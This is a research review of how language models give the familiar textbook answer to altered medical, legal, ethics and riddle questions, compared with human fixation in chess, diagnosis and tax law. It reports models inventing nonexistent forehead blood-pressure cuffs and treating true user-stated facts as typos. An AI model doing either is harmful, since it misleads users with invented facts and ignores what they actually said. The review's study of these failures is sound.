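# Language models that give the textbook answer when a professional question has been altered

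## How altered professional questions are built and scored

Language models now pass licensing exams in medicine and law. To test the limits of that ability, researchers have taken familiar professional questions, changed a fact so that the well-known answer becomes wrong, and given the altered questions to the same models. The models often give the well-known answer anyway. The tests cover diagnosis, medical ethics, law and finance, and a wrong answer proves much more in some tests than in others.

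The base case is the original, familiar question, and the altered case is the same question after a change. The familiar answer is right for the base case but wrong for the altered one. The failure discussed here occurs only when a model can solve the base case but gives the same answer to the altered case, even though the question clearly states the new fact. A similar failure in people is called the Einstellung effect, in which a known solution comes to mind and blocks a better one.

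### What models learn from text

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an immense number of examples from across the internet. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the next prediction is slightly more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, calls this stage pre-training. In post-training, developers then reward good outputs, penalise bad ones, or train the model further on text from one field. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes medical models that developers trained further on clinical notes and biomedical literature, again to predict the next piece of text.

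Many recent models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. These steps take more computing power per answer and have helped most in mathematics, coding and science. They also give a model more opportunity to account for a changed fact, though the benefit varies from test to test.

Professional textbooks, revision guides and question banks all print the standard case because students have to learn it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that exam questions are also public and widely copied online, so a model may have trained on the same questions that researchers later use to test it. This is called data contamination. To estimate it, they showed twelve models only the answer choices of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. Qwen 3.7 Plus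 reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. On average, the models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest.

That gap of 7.4 points is probably an upper limit on what memory of particular questions adds to these scores. Easy questions may be easier both to answer and to rebuild, and a model can rebuild a question it has never seen if the choices are distinctive enough. Every model also got most of its correct answers on questions it could not rebuild. But a model may have trained on a type of question without having seen the particular one. For example, a question about chest pain may be new to a model that has trained on hundreds of similar cases with the same diagnosis.

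### Four kinds of alteration

The most direct method is to change the finding that determines the correct answer. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 22-year-old man with sudden, knife-like chest pain and a family history of collapsed lung. In the base case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, and the diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. The rest of the case stays the same, including the family history, which now points to the wrong diagnosis. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to cases involving mothers and children. Clinicians swap a symptom, raise the severity, change a risk factor, shift the timing or add another illness.

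Researchers can alter a medical ethics question by removing the conflict that readers expect. In a standard teaching case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. Shelly Soffer and colleagues rewrote the case in 2025 so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where two of the researchers work.

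A cruder way to alter a multiple-choice question is to remove the correct option. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the description of the patient unchanged. In one question, the option they replaced was "Reassurance".

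Lawyers and insurers more often deal with an added exception, a condition under which a general rule does not apply. Suppose a rule requires every applicant to pass a language test unless the applicant is over 65. The base case has an applicant of 40, who must take the test, and the altered case makes the same applicant 70. Exceptions can also nest. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules of the form "A is required UNLESS B applies, UNLESS C overrides B". They printed the rules in full, so a model had only to apply them and could not fail by misremembering the law. One of their rule sets, however, is an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. No textbook contains a standard case under that statute, so an error there points to trouble with nested rules and says little about the pull of a familiar answer. (Simpson and colleagues also have a commercial interest: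 their company, Aethis, has built a rival system for applying rules.)

### Scoring a hundred pairs

Take 100 invented pairs, each a base case with its altered case. A model gets 80 of the base cases right. On the altered versions of those 80 it is right 50 times, repeats the familiar answer 20 times and gives some third answer 10 times. Researchers compute four figures from results like these:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
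|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | base cases right ÷ all pairs | 80/100 = 80% |
| Robust accuracy | pairs with both cases right ÷ all pairs | 50/100 = 50% |
| Rate of repeating the familiar answer | familiar answers on altered cases ÷ pairs with the base case right | 20/80 = 25% |
| Rate of any failure | wrong answers on altered cases ÷ pairs with the base case right | 30/80 = 37.5% |

The last two measures share a name in the literature. Chen and colleagues introduced the term Bias Trap Rate for the rate of repeating the familiar answer. Adewuyi and colleagues credit them for the measure but use a formula that counts any wrong answer on the altered case. That formula doesn't match Adewuyi and colleagues' own definition of "diagnostic fixation", which requires the model to repeat the base-case diagnosis. So the model above has a Bias Trap Rate of 25% by Chen and colleagues' definition and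 37.5% by Adewuyi and colleagues' formula.

Robust accuracy equals baseline accuracy multiplied by one minus the rate of any failure (here 80% × 62.5% = 50%), so readers can calculate that rate from the two accuracies. The gap between the two ways of counting failures can be much wider in real results. In the test by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a robust accuracy of 15.78% and a Bias Trap Rate of 51.87%. The method used by Adewuyi and colleagues would give a rate of about 71% for the same answers.

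Only the 25% directly measures how often the model returned to the familiar answer. The ten third answers are also errors, and might be worse for a real patient, but in those cases the model gave neither the familiar answer nor the correct one. The rate of any failure also includes ordinary mistakes. A model that misses one base case in five would miss about 16 of the 80 altered cases even if they were no harder than the base cases and its errors fell at random.

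The 25% figure also has limits. If each question had four options and the model guessed at random among the three wrong ones, 10 of its 30 errors would match the familiar answer by chance. Repeating the familiar answer also doesn't show why the model chose it. A model that didn't know that deep vein thrombosis can cause pulmonary embolism would reasonably diagnose a collapsed lung from the rest of the young man's case, and it would get the same score as a model that knew this but overlooked the clot.

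Removing the correct option from a question makes it impossible to measure how often a model reverts to the familiar answer, because the model can no longer choose it. A drop in accuracy then shows that the model failed, but does not show that it reverted to the familiar answer.

### Controls

A sound study must first show that the model can solve the base case. Paired designs do this automatically, and Bedi and colleagues did it by scoring the same questions in their original form. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions meant to trigger a habitual response and make it wrong, but included no matched base cases, so a wrong answer might come from ignorance. To reduce that risk, they tested knowledge that medical students learn early and kept a question only if at least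 two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new graduate. Paired studies could use the same safeguards, because a model that solves the base case may still lack the knowledge the altered case requires. Asking about the new fact separately would show whether the model has that knowledge.

Experts also have to confirm that the change produces a new correct answer. When a clinician reviewed the 100 questions that Bedi and colleagues had altered, only 68 passed. Models are much worse at writing such cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 900 altered clinical cases that six models produced, and its figures imply that roughly three in four were unusable. The most common reason was that the change did not alter the correct answer. Another 26% of the failures changed too much of the case.

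Chen and colleagues used models both to write the altered cases and to vet them. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every pair, and all three were also among the models tested. Four physicians then checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%. That is reassuring, but the familiar answer may still be defensible in some altered cases. In the case of the 22-year-old, a past clot makes an embolism more likely, but it does not exclude a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of one, so a doctor would want a scan. Scoring the familiar answer as an error in such cases overstates the models' failure.

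Harmless edits, which change the wording or a trivial detail but not the correct answer, are the control that researchers most easily forget. If accuracy falls as far after a harmless edit as after a decisive one, the model is merely inconsistent. Kim and colleagues made a harmless edit, varying each patient's age by up to ten days over 15 runs, but they used it to measure how consistent the answers were, not as a comparison for the altered facts.

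Comparison cases also catch models that apply an exception where none is warranted. A model that found an exception in every question would score well on a test made up only of exceptions. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to professional context, reports the two errors separately. Of the relevant responses, 3.5% kept to the default rule when an exception applied, and 1.3% invoked an exception whose conditions the case did not meet.

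Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions by Kim and colleagues, so the best model's 52% should be compared with that score rather than with 100%. Five is a small sample, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that expert review of their questions does not establish that they measure the Einstellung effect. But Chen and colleagues and Adewuyi and colleagues report no human scores on their altered cases, so it is unclear how many of the models' errors a tired doctor would also make.

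Finally, a result should include the model's name and the test date, because performance can change under the same name. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7 of 68 cases under the spacecraft statute. They reran each of those seven cases ten times, and the model failed all 70 attempts. By April, under the same model name, its error rate on the whole set had dropped from about 10% to 1.5%. Most published tests of altered questions used models from 2024 and 2025 that developers have since replaced, so anyone relying on those results should first look for a newer rerun.

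### Two neighbouring errors

Accepting a false statement in the question is a different error that looks similar. If a user writes that penicillin is safe for people with a penicillin allergy and asks for the dose, a model that supplies the dose has relied too much on the question. In a well-made altered question, every statement is true, and the model errs by giving one of them too little weight. Training a model to doubt users' premises might therefore reduce the first error but make the model more likely to disregard an unusual but true fact.

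Inventing facts, which specialists call hallucination, is a separate error. A model can return to the familiar answer simply by leaving the new fact out of its reasoning. The two errors sometimes occur together. One question by Kim and colleagues involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 followed the usual routine of repeating a doubtful reading, and supported this by citing special cuffs for measuring blood pressure on the forehead, which do not exist.

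## Fixation on familiar solutions in human experts

Psychologists documented the Einstellung effect in people decades before anyone tested a language model for it. *Einstellung* is German for a setting or an attitude. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) attributes the effect to familiar features of a problem, which trigger an idea that blocks a better one. An error counts as Einstellung only if the person could otherwise have found the better solution, so errors caused by a lack of knowledge do not count.

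### Luchins's water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment in 1942. He asked people to measure out an exact quantity of water using three jars of known capacity. In one problem jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B and pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves all five practice problems. Participants then went on to problems like these:

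| Jars A, B, C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

The practised formula still works when the target is 20 or 18. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of participants kept using it and missed the shorter method. That is hardly a mistake, since they got the right amount of water with some extra pouring.

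The formula fails when the target is 25. The problem looks like all the others, but only the short solution, a simple subtraction, works. After a few minutes of practice problems, 64% of people failed to find it, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice.

This problem is the closest match in Luchins's experiment to an altered case, because it looks familiar but the familiar method gives a wrong result. However, a person who tries the formula gets 42 and can see that it is not 25, while a clinical question contains no such check, and a wrong diagnosis can look as complete as the right one. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that many participants, once stuck, said the problem had no solution. The 64% therefore covers every kind of failure, including giving up, and can't be compared directly with the rate at which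 a model repeats the familiar answer.

Luchins could also give the same problem to people who had never practised the formula. This control is very hard to reproduce with language models, because a researcher can't remove what a trained model has learned from textbooks. Researchers usually compare the base case with the altered case instead, but this is a weaker control because the altered case may simply be harder.

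Pressure made the effect worse. Luchins gave the problems to 98 schoolchildren as a speed test. The experimenters told them that the results would affect their grades and remarked on how much faster younger children had been. Only three children solved the problem on which the formula fails, a failure rate of 97%, compared with 58% without the pressure.

When Luchins had participants write the warning "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, over half used the short method on the remaining problems, but others took the words as one more thing to remember. A later paper on the experiment, quoted by the psychology software maker Psychology Software Tools, describes most attempts to prevent or weaken the habit as ineffective. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) found that people did worse after more practice.

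### Chess masters

Luchins's participants had known their formula for only a few minutes, so they were not experts. Chess has real experts, and their ratings measure their skill precisely.

The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma ran an early experiment of this kind in 1990 with two matched groups of six chess players. One group got positions with a familiar winning idea and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar idea 67% of the time and the better one 11% of the time. The other group got the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar idea no longer worked, and they chose the better idea 69% of the time.

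Bilalić and colleagues extended this work to stronger players and tested whether each player could find the better solution at all. Their position contained a "smothered mate", a pattern that young players learn early, in which White gives up the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square. The smothered mate took five moves, while a less familiar checkmate took three. The researchers asked players to find the shortest win, gave them unlimited time and had them think aloud. Players who missed the three-move solution then saw the same board with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter solution intact. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second board.

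| Skill level | Players | Found the short solution with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International Master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average player) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

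When the smothered mate was possible, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the loss at three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. A player almost never loses to an opponent that much weaker. The estimate is rough because there were only six International Masters. Candidate Masters and average players also both scored zero, so the true gap between them is unknown. But tests with other positions gave similar gaps.

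Among these experts, the more skilled were less prone to fixation. The Grand Masters also noticed the smothered mate first, but then found the shorter win after a median of 7 seconds. Players who missed it had searched for 8 or 9 seconds before giving up, so longer searching does not explain the Grand Masters' success. Bilalić and colleagues think the less familiar pattern was better established in the Grand Masters' memory and came to mind in time.

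Experts also badly underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other strong players and asked how many of their peers would find the short one. The players predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but only 18% and 0% did. People who write altered questions for language models are in the same position, because they already know the catch. Guessing how well doctors or lawyers would do on such questions is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

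To see why the players failed, Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. One group got the board with both solutions. After finding the smothered mate, they said they were searching for a shorter solution, but they kept looking mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and none found the three-move win. The other group got the board with the bishop moved, and all of them found the win. They first looked about equally at the squares for each solution, then settled on the right ones shortly before announcing their answer. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to whatever supports it, while the player sincerely believes the search is open-minded.

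The familiar idea still slowed players down when it no longer worked. Players who had first struggled with the two-solution board took 78 seconds to solve the one with the bishop moved, compared with 37 seconds for players of similar strength who had not seen the first board.

The chess result most relevant to altered questions comes from *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), which included positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the blunder, and their attention gradually moved away from it. So the dramatic failures in chess involve a familiar solution that works, but not as well as another. In an altered professional question the familiar answer is wrong, and the chess evidence suggests that an expert would be slowed down but would usually avoid it. This may be harder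 in medicine, because a chess player can look a move or two ahead and see the blunder fail, whereas a doctor may wait days to learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

### Diagnosis

Much of the evidence from medicine is less direct than the evidence from chess, because doctors don't see the same patient twice with one detail changed. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in adult medicine from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. Faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and faults in the system, such as poor communication, to 65%. Inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches a first diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives.

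These figures come from reviewers who already knew that the diagnosis was wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of hindsight bias in work on diagnostic error. Judgments of premature closure seem especially prone to it, because almost any missed diagnosis looks afterwards like a case in which the doctor stopped too soon. A collection of errors also leaves out the doctors who stopped just as early and were right.

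*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment much closer to a test with altered cases. At a hospital in Rotterdam, 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases on first impression. Four of the new cases resembled cases from the first round but had a different correct diagnosis. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these look-alikes and 2.19 on the others. The researchers attribute the difference to availability bias, the tendency to judge a diagnosis more likely because it comes to mind easily.

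The first-year residents had the opposite result, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the rest. Perhaps the second-years had more stored patterns that could mislead them. But each group had only 18 people, and both differences barely reached statistical significance, so the contrast between the groups is weak evidence.

Second-year residents wrongly gave the diagnosis from the first round an average of 1.44 times when they had recently seen the similar case, and 0.72 times when they had not. Half of the apparent reversions would therefore probably have happened anyway, because the look-alike diagnosis was tempting in its own right. Tests of language models need the same correction, because a count of familiar answers on altered cases can include errors the model would have made anyway.

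Mamede and colleagues then had the residents go through the findings of the look-alike cases again in a structured way. Scores rose from 1.55 to 2.03 among the second-years and from 2.03 to 2.31 among the first-years. This is encouraging, but the residents were also trying the same cases a second time. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by two doctors, Stephen Pauker and John Wong, who objected that the researchers had not considered the extra time. They also pointed out that doctors still have no way to tell when a useful shortcut has turned into a bias.

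Reading about a disease can have a similar effect to seeing a case. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose Similar-Looking Clinical Cases*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases and diagnosed cases six hours later. Their average accuracy was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other.

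The largest study, *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), examined records of 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had a diagnosis of congestive heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, the clot in the lungs that was the correct diagnosis in the altered case of the 22-year-old man. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

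After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8% of visits with such a note and 13.4% of visits without one. When they tested patients with the note, they started 15.5 minutes later on average. They also ordered blood tests for worsening heart failure more often when there was a note, in 78.0% of visits against 71.1%. Doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.08% of visits with the note and 0.23% of those without, but within 30 days the totals were nearly equal, at 1.2% and 1.1%. This suggests that the note delayed the diagnosis and that patients with it were not at lower risk.

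Ly and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a doctor gives too much weight to an early piece of information. They cannot prove it from their data, because nurses did not write these notes at random. Patients who got one had more severe heart failure and fewer recorded signs of a clot. Doctors may also have seen things the records leave out, such as swollen legs, or heard the patient blame the heart. Ly and colleagues also think anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

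Anchoring and the Einstellung effect can lead to the same wrong diagnosis from different sources. At triage, the misleading emphasis came from a note in the patient's file, while in the chess and water-jar experiments it came from what people had learned beforehand. An altered question for a language model can contain both, since a family history of collapsed lung is a misleading cue in the question and also part of a textbook pattern. Researchers therefore have to rule out the wording of the question before attributing an error to the training data.

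### Tax law

A new or unusual tax provision can disqualify a deduction that accountants claim routinely. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Participants read a decided case and then resolved a new tax problem. In the first experiment, those who had read a relevant case made limited use of it, and experience made no difference.

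In two further experiments, the researchers tried to help participants use the decided case by having them process it in a way that suited the new problem, or by giving them several relevant cases. This improved the students' use of the cases but unexpectedly reduced the experts'. The reduction occurred among the more experienced practitioners. The extra help drew their attention to a rule they had applied so often that it was almost automatic, and the rule interfered with what they had just read. Less experienced practitioners benefited as the researchers had expected.

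*Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) gives a simpler account, in which expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a tax law they had just read, which disqualified certain standard business deductions. This task is very similar to a question with an added exception. But Wiley's account makes the result sound more general than it was. The first experiment found no difference, and only the more experienced practitioners had trouble in the other two. Expertise seems to have hurt them when the new material conflicted with a rule they used constantly.

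Critics could also object that working with a changed law is a different task from the one the experts had mastered. Bilalić and colleagues raise this objection to a bridge study by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg, arguing that new rules make a new game in which bridge experts are not experts. In that study, experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, although the experts still played better overall. The objection is weaker in tax, where the rules change often and keeping up with them is part of the job.

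The tax result, like the one for second-year residents, seems to contradict the chess result, where greater skill protected people. One possible explanation is that people first develop the habit through experience and only later learn enough about the alternatives to resist it. None of these studies followed the same people through both stages. The chess data also don't show the beginner's advantage that this explanation might suggest. The players below Candidate Master who tried the two-solution board all missed the shorter win, though many of them might have missed it on any board.

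### When the familiar answer is right

Recognising a pattern is usually a good way to solve a problem. Bilalić and colleagues describe fixation as the downside of a normally efficient mechanism, because someone who already has an adequate solution often gains little by searching for another. AHRQ reports typical estimates of diagnostic error of 10% to 15%, so doctors get most diagnoses right, presumably often by recognising a familiar pattern. In the study by Ly and colleagues, only about one visit in 90 led to a diagnosis of embolism within a month. Testing everyone would have meant scans or blood tests for many people who had no clot.

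A test made up of altered cases reverses those odds, so it can show that someone neglects exceptions, but not that their habits do more harm than good.

Missing knowledge is the main rival explanation for individual errors, and the chess table shows how easily it could be mistaken for fixation. Average players never found the three-move win, even when there was no smothered mate to distract them. A researcher who had tested them only on the board with both solutions might have called them fixated, when the problem was too hard for them. Graber and colleagues rarely found inadequate knowledge behind diagnostic errors, but their reviewers worked from records and, where possible, interviews, and it must be difficult to tell from these whether a doctor overlooked a disease or never knew that it could present that way.

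The two explanations also overlap. If the Grand Masters escaped because they knew the rarer pattern better, then more knowledge itself protects against fixation. Ly and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors could learn more about the findings that separate one diagnosis from another. They also propose that doctors see the patient's symptoms first, rather than a suggested diagnosis.

### Comparing models with people

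A researcher could test a model for the human effect by first asking what a past leg clot followed by sudden chest pain suggests, leaving out the family history and the other details of the young man's textbook case. If the model names the embolism but has the human effect, it should switch to the familiar answer when those details are added back, and do so more often than that answer's general plausibility would explain.

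The human effect also depends on experience. Luchins could produce it in minutes, and the doctors in Rotterdam developed it from cases they had just seen. A language model with the same effect would make more errors when the standard case is more common in its training data, or after a run of standard cases in the same conversation. A researcher can also add Luchins's warning to the prompt. If this general reminder to read carefully corrects the answer, the model probably had the knowledge but failed to use it.

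Selective attention is harder to establish in a model. Chess players said they were looking for alternatives while their eyes stayed on the familiar solution, and a model's written reasoning may be no more reliable as evidence of what produced its answer. Changing the decisive finding and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test. Fixation might also affect how long a model reasons. Players who had met the familiar solution took twice as long once it was gone, and a reasoning model with a similar fixation might write a longer chain of thought on an altered case even when it gets the answer right.

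Experts' fixation also depends on how wrong the familiar answer is. Chess experts missed better moves but did not play the familiar move when it was a blunder. Physicians did less well on the written questions by Kim and colleagues, so the chess results may overstate how well people avoid such errors. Still, a model that gives the familiar answer when the question plainly rules it out makes an error that every expert in Sheridan and Reingold's experiment avoided.

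## Medical-ethics dilemmas with the expected conflict removed

Researchers had already noticed that language models make mistakes on slightly altered versions of classic lateral-thinking puzzles. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, July 2025), Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang used both puzzles and ethics cases to examine whether the same thing happens in medical ethics, which students also learn from well-known cases.

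### The surgeon and the transfusion

The Surgeon's Dilemma is a puzzle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and an ambulance takes the boy to hospital. The surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, and the puzzle works because many people picture a surgeon as a man.

Soffer and colleagues' altered version states that the boy's father is the surgeon, so there is nothing left to solve. According to Mount Sinai, some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother. They may have been repeating the original puzzle's answer or applying a more general lesson about not assuming that surgeons are men. We can't tell which from this puzzle, because its familiar answer is also the one that avoids the stereotype.

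The blood-transfusion case is closer to real medical work. The usual version sets the parents' authority against their child's survival. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, so there is no conflict, yet many models still recommended overriding them.

In one respect this is a mild error, since the child gets the blood either way. But overriding parents can mean going to court or a child-protection agency, and a hospital that did this to parents who had agreed would waste time and lose their trust. The answers are also harder to mark than answers to a riddle, because a reply can mention the familiar answer without making the error. For example, a model might recommend the transfusion, note the parents' consent and add that a court could have overruled a refusal.

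The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models. Error rates have to come from the paper's supplementary tables, which list the mistakes by model and by question, because Mount Sinai's summary refers only to "some" models and "many" models.

Seventy answers to one question can show whether a model fails it every time or only occasionally, but not how it would do on another dilemma. If a model fails the transfusion case ten times out of ten and passes a second case ten times out of ten, its error rate is 50%, but a third case could easily move that to 33% or 67%. Answers from different models also aren't fully independent, because models that learned from much of the same web text will tend to share mistakes.

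How the researchers chose the cases matters even more. They describe their table as showing examples "where LLMs struggled", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). These examples show that the failure occurs, which is worth knowing because the paper also notes that medical schools have begun to use ChatGPT in ethics tutorials. But they don't show how often those schools should expect a bad answer, or whether heavily repeated training examples cause the failure, as Soffer and colleagues believe.

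### Larger sets of altered riddles

Riddles are easier to collect than ethics cases, so the larger tests use them. An early set from 2024, by Sean Williams and James Huckle, had 30 easy problems, only 12 of them logic puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers were obvious.

One of the puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. With these numbers they can't, and the proof takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

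Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a similar test on newer models. They paired 30 riddles with altered versions that lacked the trick, and gave each one to nine models ten times. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The researchers also gave six riddles each to 100 people from Princeton University's participant pool. The table shows some of the results from both tests.

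| Test | Who answered | Original right | Altered version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Malek and colleagues | o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Malek and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| Malek and colleagues | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
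| Fascendini and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model in both tests did worse on the easier version, while the people did better. The two halves of the table shouldn't be read as a trend over time, because the puzzles differ and Fascendini and colleagues ran their models without reasoning modes. But models from early 2026 still showed the failure, to very different degrees. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63.

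These figures count all wrong answers, some of which may have nothing to do with the original riddle. Malek and colleagues checked this by reading the solutions. OpenAI's o1 got 39 of the 97 altered puzzles wrong, and in 22 of those it gave almost exactly the solution to the original. In Fascendini and colleagues' test, 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick, which is a looser measure because the trick may be a new one.

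A model can give a correct answer while still relying on the textbook solution. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the proof for the original numbers and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, a 2026 test of classic probability paradoxes, similarly found that several models gave the usual "switch" answer to a problem whose structure had changed.

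It is hard to say whether reasoning models are less prone to this. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 59.7% of them right, and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o got 29.5%. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, and found the opposite. On 80 altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 67.7% without reasoning and 37.2% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 52.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so a few of those ideas could account for much of the drop.

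The best indication for newer models comes from *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), where reasoning added about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its 100 questions are trick questions rather than altered riddles, but the results give little reason to think that reasoning alone would have corrected the errors of the two models in the table.

### Is the model correcting a slip?

If someone tells a friend that a cowboy rode in on Sunday, stayed one night and left on Monday, and asks how this is possible, the friend may well reply, "You mean he left on Sunday. It's the name of his horse." The friend has understood the sentence and concluded that the speaker got the riddle wrong. People often make such corrections, and a model that answers the question its user probably meant to ask is arguably being helpful. On this view, many of the errors above are reasonable guesses about a mistyped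 riddle.

The altered surgeon puzzle is especially open to this objection. People rarely ask who the surgeon is when the story already identifies him as the boy's father. If the story also leaves the father in the car, it nearly contradicts itself, and a reader might suspect a mistake or decide that the boy has two fathers.

Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes assume a question contains a typo, a translation mistake or some other input error, a pattern they call "Input Distrust". One puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Another puzzle described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", which a model changed to "temporarily infertile" so that it could use the Fibonacci sequence, famously used to count multiplying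 rabbits. Neither change seems a sensible reading of what the user meant.

The models' early reasoning usually reflected the altered facts, too. Jang and colleagues used another model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning matched the conditions in the question. For Qwen3-32B on the altered puzzles, they did in 96% of attempts, but only 38% of those attempts ended in the right answer. Misreading therefore can't explain most of the failures. The model either explicitly set the facts aside or gradually stopped using them.

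Fascendini and colleagues address the related objection that riddle-like questions nearly always have a trick, so looking for one is a rational bet. They reply that this only renames the behaviour, since the models still don't check whether the content calls for a trick. This reply is too quick, because a model that detects the word "Monday" and classifies it as a mistake has checked the content and reached a conclusion the researchers didn't want.

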